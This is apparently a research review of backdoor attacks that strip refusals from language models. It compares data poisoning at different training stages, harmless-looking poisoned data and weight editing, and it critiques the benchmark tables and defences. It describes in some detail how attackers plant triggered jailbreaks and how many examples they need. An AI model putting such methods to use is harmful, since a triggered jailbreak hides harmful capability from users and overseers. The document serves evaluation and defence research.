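| Attack | No refusals added: with / without trigger | Refusals added: with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 75% / 70% | 62% / 5% |
| CTBA | 65% / 73% | 67% / 0% |
| MTBA | 64% / 66% | 52% / 1% |
| Sleeper | 70% / 73% | 60% / 1% |
| VPI | 73% / 73% | 63% / 0% |

Without the added refusals, the trigger effect is close to zero or negative, so these models had stopped refusing whether or not the trigger was present. Adding the refusals raises the effect to between 51 and 67 points. Kong and colleagues attribute the first result to the harmful content of the poisoned examples, but their second experiment used the same kind of content and produced working backdoors. Both experiments drew their training and test requests from the same collection, so they are better evidence about how much the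 behavior depends on the trigger than about how far it generalizes.

Guo and colleagues compared the two training methods more directly, using Qwen2.5-3B and 200 poisoned examples for each. On harmful requests similar to the training data, the fine-tuned backdoor reached 78.8% and the RLVR backdoor 68.9%, against 13.9% for the unpoisoned model. On harmful tasks for AI agents and requests for dangerous code, which were unlike the training data, the fine-tuned backdoor reached 38.9% and the RLVR backdoor 81.9%, against 21.7% for the unpoisoned model. The gain over the unpoisoned model therefore fell from 65 to 17 percentage points for fine-tuning on the unfamiliar requests, but rose slightly from 55 to 60 for RLVR.

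This result is the best support for the weaker version of Rando and Tramèr's claim, which is that reinforcement learning spreads the behavior further than fine-tuning does. The comparison is confounded, however, because the fine-tuned backdoor used one short trigger word, while the RLVR backdoor used its long instructions, which raise compliance even in an unpoisoned model. The fine-tuned model also trained only on harmful questions with harmful answers, with no refusals for contrast.

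Supervised fine-tuning can therefore plant a backdoor that works on unseen requests, at least when the chat model already refuses harmful requests and the poisoned answers clearly comply. It is less certain that the backdoor works as well on entirely new kinds of harm. Settling this would require an experiment that varies only the training method and keeps the starting model, trigger and poisoned requests the same.

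### How many fine-tuning examples it takes

Souly and colleagues mainly tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. When they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR. This held for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, although GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues likewise found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in RLVR training sets of different sizes.

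If this holds in general, a larger dataset gives little protection, and a low poisoning rate is not reassuring by itself. But Souly and colleagues always matched the number of untriggered refusals to the number of poisoned examples, so only the harmless data grew. A developer's own safety data might contain thousands of refusals of harmful requests, and the experiments do not show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to overcome them.

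After fine-tuning, the closely examined model also refused 39% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6% before. The rate rose to 29% in a model fine-tuned without any poisoned examples, so the poison was not the main cause.

### Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data

The fine-tuning attacks above put harmful questions and answers into the training data, where a safety filter can find them. After Kong and colleagues ran such a filter over the poisoned data, the five BackdoorLLM attacks mostly stopped working. On the four chat models they tested, none of these attacks reached a triggered ASR above 17% as judged by GPT-4o, or above 37% as measured by a simple search for refusal phrases.

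Their own attack needs the same access, the ability to add examples to someone else's fine-tuning data, but the examples contain only harmless questions with helpful answers. The trigger becomes associated with a particular agreeable way of starting an answer. When a harmful request includes the trigger, the model starts in that way and then tends to carry on. With 50 poisoned examples among 500, the results as judged by GPT-4o were:

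| Model | Unfiltered data: with / without trigger | Filtered data: with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% / 12% | 87% / 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% / 3% | 85% / 2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 78% / 8% | 69% / 3% |
| InternLM-3-8B | 73% / 3% | 81% / 4% |

Filtering seems to help the attack on three models and hurt it on the fourth. With only 120 test requests, differences of this size may be partly noise.

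A model that starts by agreeing to a harmful request may still not answer it. When Kong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only to begin its answers with agreement, the model often agreed and then refused. A search for refusal phrases counted 46% of the triggered answers as successes, but GPT-4o counted only 12.5%. This is another reason to be cautious about the 100% rate in *The 'Sure' Trap*.

The trigger itself accounts for some of the attack's success. Kong and colleagues used optimization to find a string that already inclines models to agree, and this string could get harmful answers from models that had not been trained on the poisoned data. It worked less well alone than the full attack did, so the fine-tuning also contributed. But the main results don't include a triggered rate for the unpoisoned models, so subtracting the untriggered rate from the triggered rate overstates the poison's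 effect.

### Editing a finished model

Chen and colleagues' own attack, JailbreakEdit, doesn't require poisoned training data. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights, for example by downloading an open model, which they can then alter and upload again. This rules out closed models unless the attacker works for the developer or has stolen the weights.

The method treats one layer of the model as a kind of lookup table, in which one internal pattern retrieves another. It calculates a single change to that layer, so that the pattern produced by the trigger retrieves one that makes the model start its answer with agreement. The attack on a 7B model took about 16 seconds on one graphics processor. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,174 harmful prompts from three collections:

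| Model | Edited, with trigger | Edited, without trigger | Original, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.9% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 76.2% | 19.9% | 21.5% |

Vicuna has the highest triggered ASR but the smallest trigger effect, at 39 points, compared with 52 for Llama-2 and 56 for ChatGLM2. It already answered about 40% of the harmful prompts before editing.

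Earlier editing techniques could make a model start its response with one chosen word, but the model often still refused. Chen and colleagues targeted several phrases of agreement at once, which they believe makes compliance more stable. The version reported in the table used four phrases and beat the older techniques on two of the three prompt collections for Llama-2. A version with sixteen phrases beat them on all three, with rates between 69% and 75%.

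Chen and colleagues call the backdoor universal, and the answers cover a wide range of requests. But they calculated the edit using prompts meant to cover most of the topics that models refuse to discuss, so their tests do not show that the trigger would work on a topic those prompts left out.

### Poisoning the pretraining text

Pretraining is the stage that outsiders can reach most easily, because developers collect much of the text from the public web, but it is also the stage where refusal removal has failed. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned. For refusal removal, the poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a harmful request containing the trigger received a harmful answer. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, using supervised fine-tuning followed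 by preference optimization.

After that training, the trigger did not consistently make the models less safe than models pretrained on clean text. The three other target behaviors, which included producing gibberish and repeating the user's prompt, survived the same training, and gibberish did so even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues tested the lower rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack, so that figure does not apply to refusal removal.

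Still, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, which unpoisoned models did not do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, were too weak to learn behavior as complex as answering a harmful request coherently, so a more capable model might learn it.

Another explanation follows from Souly and colleagues' point that, before safety training, a model normally continues harmful text with more harmful text. At that stage, poisoned chats that show compliance after the trigger teach the model almost nothing about the trigger, because it would have complied anyway. Safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the poison. Gibberish, by contrast, is abnormal from the start, so the model can link it to the trigger, and ordinary safety data does nothing to correct it.

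Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which planted behaviors did survive safety training. The two results do not contradict each other, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned pretraining data. In their best-known result, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger made these models produce gibberish, and in a second set of pretraining experiments it made the model switch from English to German. The team would have preferred to study refusal removal, but measuring it would have required putting every model through safety training first. All their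 evidence on harmful compliance comes from the fine-tuning experiments described above.

The paper reports a test of whether the language switch would survive simulated safety training, which taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. The paper states that it does not demonstrate an attack that starts in pretraining and lasts through realistic later training, so the figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many it would take to plant refusal removal through the web.

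### Comparing the stages

The table collects the results for refusal removal only.

| Stage | Attacker's access | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Adds documents to the training text | 0.1% of tokens | No measurable loss of safety after later training |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Adds harmful examples and matching refusals | 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 | 96% with the trigger, 0% without |
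| Supervised fine-tuning, harmless-looking data (Kong and colleagues) | Adds harmless examples | 50 examples in 500 | 73–79% with the trigger, 3–12% without |
| RLHF (Rando and Tramèr) | Writes prompts and ranks answers | About 5% of rankings, or 2,100 conversations | More harmful answers with the trigger; no success rate reported |
| RLVR (Guo and colleagues) | Adds prompts | 200 prompts, about 2% | 61–76% with the trigger, counting any success in eight attempts |
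| Weight editing (Chen and colleagues) | Changes the model's weights | None | 63–87% with the trigger, 11–48% without |

The table does not rank the attacks by strength, because the results come from different judges, test requests and ways of counting success. The amounts of poison aren't comparable either, since a ranked pair of answers gives a model much less information than a full harmful answer does. An attacker who edits weights also has an advantage over one who plants text on the web, because only the first can test the result and try again.

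The models also differ in size, and the evidence about size is mixed. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7B and 13B models. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded somewhat less often on the larger Qwen models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data. Larger models generally learned harmful behavior faster, but the refusal-removing data had no trigger, so the models became less safe for every user. They used a trigger only for insecure code, where they call the evidence on size suggestive but inconclusive.

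The most important difference is whether the model is trained further after the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues measured their backdoor after two rounds of safety training, while in the other rows the researchers measured it straight after planting it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless examples, the ASR fell to nearly zero.

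## How comparative tables rank attacks on refusal removal

Scores from separate papers are hard to rank because each team chooses its own models, test requests and judge. A benchmark runs many attacks under the same conditions, which should make the comparison fairer. BackdoorLLM is a good place to start because its main table includes scores for refusal removal, forced refusal and sentiment steering.

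Li and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. Their training data for Llama-2-7B contained 400 harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without it, paired with refusals. They kept 120 AdvBench requests for testing. The main table covers four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). Each model has one row for its original state and one for each of five data-poisoning attacks.

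### What the rows compare

The rows mostly compare triggers rather than methods, although they are named after published attacks. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues used the same fine-tuning procedure and settings for all five attacks and changed only the trigger's wording and its place in the request. For the "Sleeper" row, for example, they took the idea of using a year as the trigger from *Sleeper Agents* but did not reproduce that project's much larger training effort. Two of the five attacks only recombine the triggers of the other three.

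The table lists the Llama-2-7B results in order of triggered ASR. The trigger effects are differences between the published rates and do not appear in the benchmark.

| Attack | Trigger | Refusal removal: with / without trigger | Trigger effect | Steering: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A made-up word at a random place | 87.9% / 35.4% | 52.5 | 65.0% |
| CTBA | All three triggers at once, in separate places | 84.9% / 27.3% | 57.6 | 63.3% |
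| MTBA | One of the three triggers, chosen at random | 83.8% / 36.4% | 47.5 | 18.6% |
| Sleeper | A phrase giving the year, at the start | 82.8% / 32.3% | 50.5 | 5.1% |
| VPI | A phrase naming a topic, at the start | 81.8% / 38.4% | 43.4 | 13.8% |

Steering scores ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the trigger, while refusal removal scores ranged only from 82% to 88%. Li and colleagues suggest that Sleeper did badly at steering because a number is not distinctive enough for the model to associate with the target behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger removed refusals 83% of the time. The target behavior probably matters too. The steering attack had to teach the model a stock insult that it would never normally produce, whereas refusal removal lets the model give answers it can already produce, so a weaker association may be enough.

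### Whether the order means anything

The published percentages for Llama-2-7B do not fit the stated 120 test requests. A score of 87.88% would require about 105.5 successes out of 120, but it matches 87 out of 99. The other four triggered scores match 81, 82, 83 and 84 successes out of 99. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The error estimates below assume 99 requests and are not from the paper.

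With 99 requests and a success rate near 84%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The gap between BadNets and VPI is 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +16. If all five triggers were equally effective and the tests were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 8 or 9 points between the best and the worst, which is larger than the actual gap.

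The five backdoored models presumably faced the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more sensitive, but it would still not make the order of the five attacks on Llama-2-7B meaningful. In the best case for BadNets, its model complied with every request that the VPI model complied with, plus six more. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time for any one pair of attacks, and comparing ten pairs makes finding one more likely. The differences in steering are real, even though several of those scores are consistent with only about 60 test prompts, not the stated 200.

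The ranking also changes from model to model. VPI comes last on Llama-2-7B but first on Llama-2-13B, where it scores 96.0% and MTBA scores 83.8%. The sample of requests probably doesn't explain this 12-point gap, but variation in training might. Two backdoors trained with the same recipe can turn out differently, and the main table has only one score for each combination of attack and model.

An appendix table gives some idea of how large that variation might be. Li and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 400 for three of the triggers. They do not name the model, but at 400 examples BadNets scores 87.88%, which matches the Llama-2-7B row of the main table to the second decimal and matches no other row. If it is the same model, the two tables should agree for the other triggers too:

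| Attack | Main table, Llama-2-7B | Appendix, 400 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Sleeper | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| VPI | 81.8% | 89.5% |

The comparative tables do not rank the attacks consistently. BadNets scores highest of the three attacks in the main table but lowest in the appendix, where Sleeper's score is 12 points higher than in the main table. Either the team retrained or retested the models, or the appendix describes a different model that happens to have the same BadNets score. In the first case, repeating the same attack changed its score by twice the gap between the best and worst triggers on Llama-2-7B.

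Another appendix table reports three of the attacks on Qwen-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with scores from 81% to 100%. These scores seem to be based on even fewer requests, since 84.21% is 16 out of 19 and 89.47% is 17 out of 19. Li and colleagues suggest that alignment or size might explain why Sleeper falls from 100% on Qwen to 85.7% on the Llama model, but with about 20 requests, that is a difference of two or three answers. The scores do show that the attacks work on a larger model and on one from another family.

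CTBA has the largest trigger effect on three of the four main models, perhaps because a model can more easily distinguish a combination of three phrases from ordinary text. However, a trigger effect combines the sampling errors of two scores, so its margin of error on Llama-2-7B is about 11 points, which is larger than CTBA's 5-point lead there.

### Ranking the models by trigger effect

The table is more informative about models than about triggers if the reader looks at both columns. The averages below are calculated from individual rows because some printed averages are wrong. The last column shows the original model's compliance with untriggered requests.

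| Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Trigger effect | Before poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 10.3% | 79.5 | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.9% | 57.6% | 31.2 | 84.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84.2% | 34.0% | 50.3 | 21.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.2% | 36.0% | 48.2 | 34.1% |

Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B look almost equally vulnerable when ranked by triggered ASR, but ranking by trigger effect keeps Llama-2-13B first and drops Mistral-7B from second to last. An attacker gains most from the trigger in the model that refuses most reliably without it, which is also the model with the most effective safety training.

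Even the trigger effect overstates how much the attacks on Mistral achieved. The original Mistral complied with 84% of the harmful requests, while the backdoored versions complied with 58% when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning had made the model refuse more often, presumably because the training data included refusals. The trigger raised compliance to 89%, only slightly above the rate of the original model, which anyone could download. Most of the 31-point trigger effect therefore comes from the refusals that the attacker's own training added. Li and colleagues take the high untriggered rates of two of the backdoored Mistral models as a sign that the model was already prone to comply. That is true, but the original model complied even more often than those two did without the trigger.

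The rates before poisoning are uncertain for the two Llama-2 models. All four published figures for the original models are consistent with a test of 19 requests, so the 21.1% for Llama-2-7B would be 4 out of 19, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 43%. The backdoored versions averaged 34% without the trigger, which is within that interval, so these numbers don't show whether poisoning made Llama-2-7B more compliant in general.

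### How the benchmark judged success

Li and colleagues do not state how they decided whether an answer to a harmful request counted as successful refusal removal in their main table, although they name a classifier for toxic statements and describe GPT-4's role in one of the defences. The omission matters because the choice of judge can change a score by tens of points, as it did when Kong and colleagues compared a phrase search with GPT-4o.

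The untriggered rates suggest a lenient judge. In BackdoorLLM's main table, the original Llama-3-8B complied with 34% of AdvBench requests. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B on 208 AdvBench requests, and its judge found no harmful answers. A separate BackdoorLLM table, discussed below, puts the same unmodified Llama-3-8B at 68% on AdvBench. A search for refusal phrases could produce rates like these by counting evasive or confused answers as compliance, but this is a guess. Differences in the instructions accompanying each request could also contribute.

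A lenient judge would inflate the scores both with and without the trigger, so subtracting one from the other removes some of the inflation. But if the judge counts unhelpful answers as successes more often when the trigger is present, the difference still overstates the trigger's effect.

The benchmark's tables also contain clear errors. The main table's caption swaps the meanings of the two ASR columns. The printed average for forced refusal on Llama-2-7B is 92.09%, but its five rows average 84.09%. Two of the printed averages for refusal removal are off by less than a point. More seriously, the undefended refusal-removal scores in the defence table are identical to the sentiment-classification scores in the main table. Li and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Neither the conference abstract nor the slides, *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025),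 which refer readers back to the paper for further results, contain a correction. Li and colleagues have released backdoored models on Hugging Face, so another team could resolve much of this by rescoring them and stating which judge it used.

### Attacks outside the main table

BackdoorLLM covers eight attacks, but only the five data-poisoning attacks have refusal-removal scores in a shared table. A sixth, the Trojan Activation Attack, has its scores in a separate table. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as the model runs. Nothing in the user's text activates it, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here, and "with trigger" means only that someone has switched the intervention on.

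Li and colleagues tested it with two kinds of prompt. In the free-form version, the model has to carry out the harmful request. In the choice version, it picks between two ready-made answers, one of them from a model without safety training.

| Model | Free-form: without / with intervention | Choice: without / with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% / 51.2% | 24.0% / 67.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.3% / 25.4% | 25.2% / 98.5% |
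| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% / 67.7% | 67.7% / 94.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 19.2% / 70.2% | 5.2% / 71.9% |

The paper concludes that the attack fails on more capable models, citing the free-form result for Llama-2-13B. On the same model, though, the choice prompts gave the highest score in the table. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the intervention changed which answer the two stronger models preferred but did not get them to write a harmful answer themselves. Only the free-form results resemble the test in the main table.

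These results are not directly comparable with the main table for two other reasons. The percentages are consistent with testing on all 520 AdvBench requests, which would include the 400 that Li and colleagues set aside for constructing the attack. Li and colleagues also tried several intervention strengths on each model and looked for the one with the highest success rate at acceptable text quality, so each score is the best of several attempts.

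BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights, has no refusal-removal score. Li and colleagues tested it on two classification tasks and on what they call sentiment steering, and found that larger and better-aligned models resisted it. The same resistance can't be assumed for refusal removal, because Chen and colleagues' editing attack removed refusals in Llama-2-7B, which Li and colleagues also tested. The remaining attack, BadChain, manipulates worked examples in the prompt, and the benchmark applies it only to reasoning problems.

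### A second benchmark with different scores

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang et al., 2025) reports more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks, six of which were tested on AdvBench requests. The test used 400 requests, so the standard error is at most 2.5 points. A language model judged the answers by written rules, which don't count a bare promise to help or an unrelated answer as a success. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on requests that contain the trigger.

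| Model | BadNets (one word) | GBTL (optimized word) | CBA (two words) | UBA (short phrase) | TPLLM (two sentences) | VPI (instruction-like phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0% | 27.5% | 69.0% | 85.5% | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0% | 49.0% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 88.0% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.0% | 58.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.5% | 33.0% | 31.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
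| Vicuna-7B | 81.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 26.5% |
| Baichuan-7B | 81.0% | 37.5% | 50.5% | 84.5% | 86.5% | 55.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 19.0% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 64.0% | 19.0% | 20.5% |

Unlike in BackdoorLLM, the attacks' scores here differ by far more than sampling error. On Llama-2-7B they range from 15% to 87%. BadNets scores 44%, half its score in BackdoorLLM, and VPI scores 15%, compared with 82% in BackdoorLLM.

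Some of the reasons are differences between attacks that share a name. For BadNets, both benchmarks use a single word as the trigger, but the word and its position differ. For VPI, the trigger is a topic of conversation in the original paper and a fixed phrase in BackdoorLLM. In ELBA-Bench, Liu and colleagues first tried a phrase about a political topic, found it essentially ineffective for refusal removal, and replaced it with one that reads like an instruction to get around safeguards. ELBA-Bench also used only 100 poisoned examples, compared with 400 in BackdoorLLM. This is unlikely to explain the BadNets result by itself, because the BackdoorLLM appendix gives 82.7% for 100 examples.

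Liu and colleagues conclude that longer triggers work better for tasks like this one. The comparison on Llama-2-7B strongly supports that conclusion. But the single word scores within sampling error of the two sentences on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, the same as them on Falcon, and 7.5 points higher on Vicuna. The optimized word's low scores are weak evidence about optimization in general, because Liu and colleagues optimized it for classifying movie reviews and then reused it for harmful requests.

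The main weakness of ELBA-Bench is that it does not clearly report how models behave without the trigger. Its AdvBench results include a "refusal rate", which the paper defines as the share of poisoned samples that the model refuses. Under that definition, Llama-2-7B backdoored with the BadNets trigger would refuse 96.5% of triggered requests and comply with 44% of them, which is hardly possible. The refusal rate probably refers to requests without the trigger. If so, most of the backdoored models seldom complied without it, but the VPI version of Llama-3-8B refused only 48% of untriggered requests. Much of its triggered score of 89%, the highest for that model, would then be due to a general loss of refusals.

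The benchmark reports a "false trigger rate" for its six classification tasks, but uses the term differently, to mean how often the backdoor activates when the trigger appears in the wrong part of the input. The AdvBench table also omits the unpoisoned models, so readers can't calculate how much the poisoning added.

### Older attacks, measured again

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who poisoned pretraining text) compared their new attack with several older ones. They used 208 AdvBench requests and gave their judge, an open model from OpenAI, the same four rules Liu and colleagues used. The table gives their results before any defence, along with trigger effects calculated from those results by subtraction.

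| Attack | Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Trigger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fine-tuned backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 3.4% | 91.8 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.0% | 2.4% | 96.6 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 1.4% | 3.4% | −2.0 |
| Long Trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 1.4% | 95.7 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 98.6% | 1.9% | 96.7 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 22.0% | 1.4% | 20.6 |
| JailbreakLoRA, loss variant | Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 98.1% | −0.5 |
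| | Qwen3.5-9B | 96.2% | 97.1% | −0.9 |
| JailbreakLoRA, gradient variant | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.3% | 53.4% | −11.1 |
| Rando and Tramèr's released model | Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | Not reported | – |
| Sleeper Agents reproduction | Mistral-7B | 93.2% | Not reported | – |

The JailbreakLoRA attack hides refusal removal in a small add-on for a model, and its two variants balance the competing training goals differently. The loss variant would rank first on Llama-3.1-8B in a table that reported only triggered ASR. But the model trained with it complied with 203 of the 208 requests when they contained the trigger and 204 when they did not. The unmodified model complied with none, so the training removed refusals for every user, and the high ASR is not evidence of a working backdoor.

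This result applies to the reproduction of JailbreakLoRA and may not hold for the original. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say they followed the original settings apart from necessary adaptations, but researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to spend long improving its competitors. The same caution applies to Gemma, where a conventional backdoor scored only 1.4%, compared with 99% on Qwen. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety training may make its refusals harder to change, but the old training recipe may also have needed adjusting for a new model.

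The two attacks at the bottom of the table avoid this doubt, because Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested released models instead of training new ones. Rando and Tramèr's 7B model scored 26.9%, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured about 89% with the trigger on a 7B model that Rando and Tramèr released. The two teams may have tested different releases, since Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not give the poisoning rate of theirs, but the gap more likely comes from how the answers were judged. Chen and colleagues' classifier could accept the model's one-sentence answers, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues required detailed harmful content. Both rates could be accurate, but the lower one better estimates how often the answers would be useful.

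The Sleeper Agents score is for another team's reproduction and is based on 88 requests about code and cybersecurity. The 93.2% figure is difficult to interpret without the rate for requests that lack the trigger. An earlier version of Mistral-7B already complied with 84% of BackdoorLLM's requests before any poisoning.

The simplest attack, a short trigger planted by ordinary fine-tuning, gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between studies. Four teams have now tested a version of it on very similar models:

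| Study | Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 86.9% | 36.7% | Not stated |
| Kong and colleagues, refusals added | Llama-3-8B | 62% | 5% | GPT-4o |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 78.0% | Not clearly reported | Language model with written rules |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 3.4% | Open OpenAI model with the same rules |

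The triggered scores span 33 points, compared with 9 points for the five triggers in BackdoorLLM on the same Llama-3-8B. Who measured an attack, and how, is therefore a better guide to how well it works than its position in any one table.

### What a fair table has to report

A comparative table should report at least the ASR with and without the trigger, on the same requests, for both the backdoored and the unpoisoned model. With these four numbers, readers could distinguish the loss variant of JailbreakLoRA from a real backdoor and see how little the attacks on Mistral gained. The unpoisoned model should be tested with the trigger too because some triggers, such as the long instructions of Guo and colleagues, raise compliance even without poisoning.

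A newer collection of backdoored models suggests two further controls. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted refusal removal in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared the general abilities of these models with those of models given the same kind of fine-tuning without poison, which separates the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning. They also added thousands of other words to the harmful requests, one at a time. Most of the backdoored models rarely complied when the trigger was absent, but many unrelated words also produced high success rates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the words tested. A model can therefore have a low false-trigger rate on plain requests and still be easy to unlock in general, so a fair table would also score requests with an irrelevant word in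 the trigger's place.

Hughes and colleagues also tested their backdoors on three collections of harmful requests not used in training, and the attack worked on all three. Such collections may still share topics with the training data, so a fair table would give separate scores for topics absent from training.

The judge's identity, its rules and the number of attempts per request belong in the table or directly beneath it. Otherwise, Guo and colleagues' best-of-eight scores would look comparable with scores from a single attempt. For refusal removal, a second score for the usefulness of the answers would help distinguish models like Rando and Tramèr's from those that give full answers. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar concern about judging forced refusal, where a strict search for the planted sentence can miss other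 abnormal refusals.

Sample size is the hardest requirement to meet with current test sets. If researchers compared only total scores, they would need about 550 requests per attack to detect a difference between 88% and 82% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. AdvBench has only 520, and attackers need some of those for training. If the result for each request were published, researchers could compare attacks on identical requests and would need fewer of them. They would also have to train each backdoor several times and report the spread, because adding test requests does not measure how much a score varies between training runs.

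## Tests of defences against triggered jailbreaks and forced refusals

A developer who suspects that a model contains a backdoor usually does not know the trigger. Most defences therefore try to weaken any backdoor without finding it first. Li and colleagues tested seven defences on the attacks in BackdoorLLM and found that the defences worked far better against forced refusal than against refusal removal. Experiments from 2026 partly support and partly contradict that finding, but the benchmark's numbers need correcting before anyone can compare them with later results.

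### How the defences work

Clean fine-tuning trains the suspect model a little further on ordinary requests with good answers, to try to overwrite the backdoor. Realignment instead uses harmful requests paired with refusals, so it trains the behavior that a refusal-removing trigger switches off.

Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero. A common version, Wanda, picks weights that are small and act on weak internal signals. This could remove a backdoor, which may sit in parts of the model that ordinary text hardly uses.

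*CleanGen* (Li et al., 2025), by a different team from BackdoorLLM's, describes a defence that runs a second model alongside the suspect one, without changing the suspect model's weights. When the suspect model gives a high probability to a word fragment and the second model gives it a low one, CleanGen substitutes the second model's choice. The second model can be imperfect, but the same attacker must not have tampered with it.

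Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) observed in *CROW* that as a clean language model processes text, its internal state changes smoothly from one layer to the next, whereas a backdoored model's state changes erratically when the trigger is present. CROW fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset while penalizing abrupt changes between layers, including those it provokes by slightly disturbing the model.

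*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes BEEAR as alternating between two steps. First, it searches for a disturbance to the model's internal state that makes the model comply with harmful requests, as an unknown trigger might. Then it trains the model to answer safely despite the disturbance.

### Correcting the benchmark's defence table

Li and colleagues applied six of their seven defences to backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and reported the attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger was present. CleanGen cut the ASR for forced refusal to 0.09%, and CROW cut it to 4.66%. For refusal removal, the ASR was still 42.22% with CleanGen and 85.62% with CROW.

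The table gives an average ASR of 96.14% for refusal removal before any defence. This figure almost certainly comes from a copying error, because the five scores behind it (100.00, 95.45, 98.81, 87.50 and 98.94) are identical to the main table's scores for sentiment classification. The main table's average for refusal removal on the same model is 84.24%.

The paper's text also fits the lower figure better. Li and colleagues write that some defences, including CROW and fine-tuning, raised the ASR for refusal removal. No defence raises any of those scores in the printed table, but with the main table's scores as the baseline, CROW raises four of the five and fine-tuning raises two.

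The table below shows the averages over the five attacks, with the change in refusal removal calculated both ways.

| Defence | Forced refusal | Refusal removal | Change from printed 96.1% | Change from corrected 84.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | −12.3 | −0.4 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 81.5% | 83.0% | −13.1 | −1.2 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | −10.5 | +1.4 |
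| Changing the temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | −12.6 | −0.7 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | −10.5 | +1.4 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | −53.9 | −42.0 |

After the correction, five of the six defences had no detectable effect on refusal removal, although all six appeared to help a little in the printed figures. Iwahana and colleagues, who built on the benchmark's code, confirm that it tests refusal removal on 99 requests, so a change of one or two points reflects only one or two requests and is not evidence of an effect.

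The error is in the May 2025 revision, which came out before the NeurIPS version, so the published proceedings may contain a corrected table. Correcting the error strengthens Li and colleagues' main conclusion for every defence except CleanGen, whose result needs a different adjustment.

### What a perfect defence would achieve

A defence that completely disabled the trigger would make the model treat triggered and untriggered requests alike. The score for forced refusal would then fall close to zero, because the backdoored models gave the target refusal to only about 1% of ordinary requests without the trigger. The score for refusal removal would fall only to about 34% for the backdoored Llama-2-7B models, because they already complied with that share of harmful requests without the trigger.

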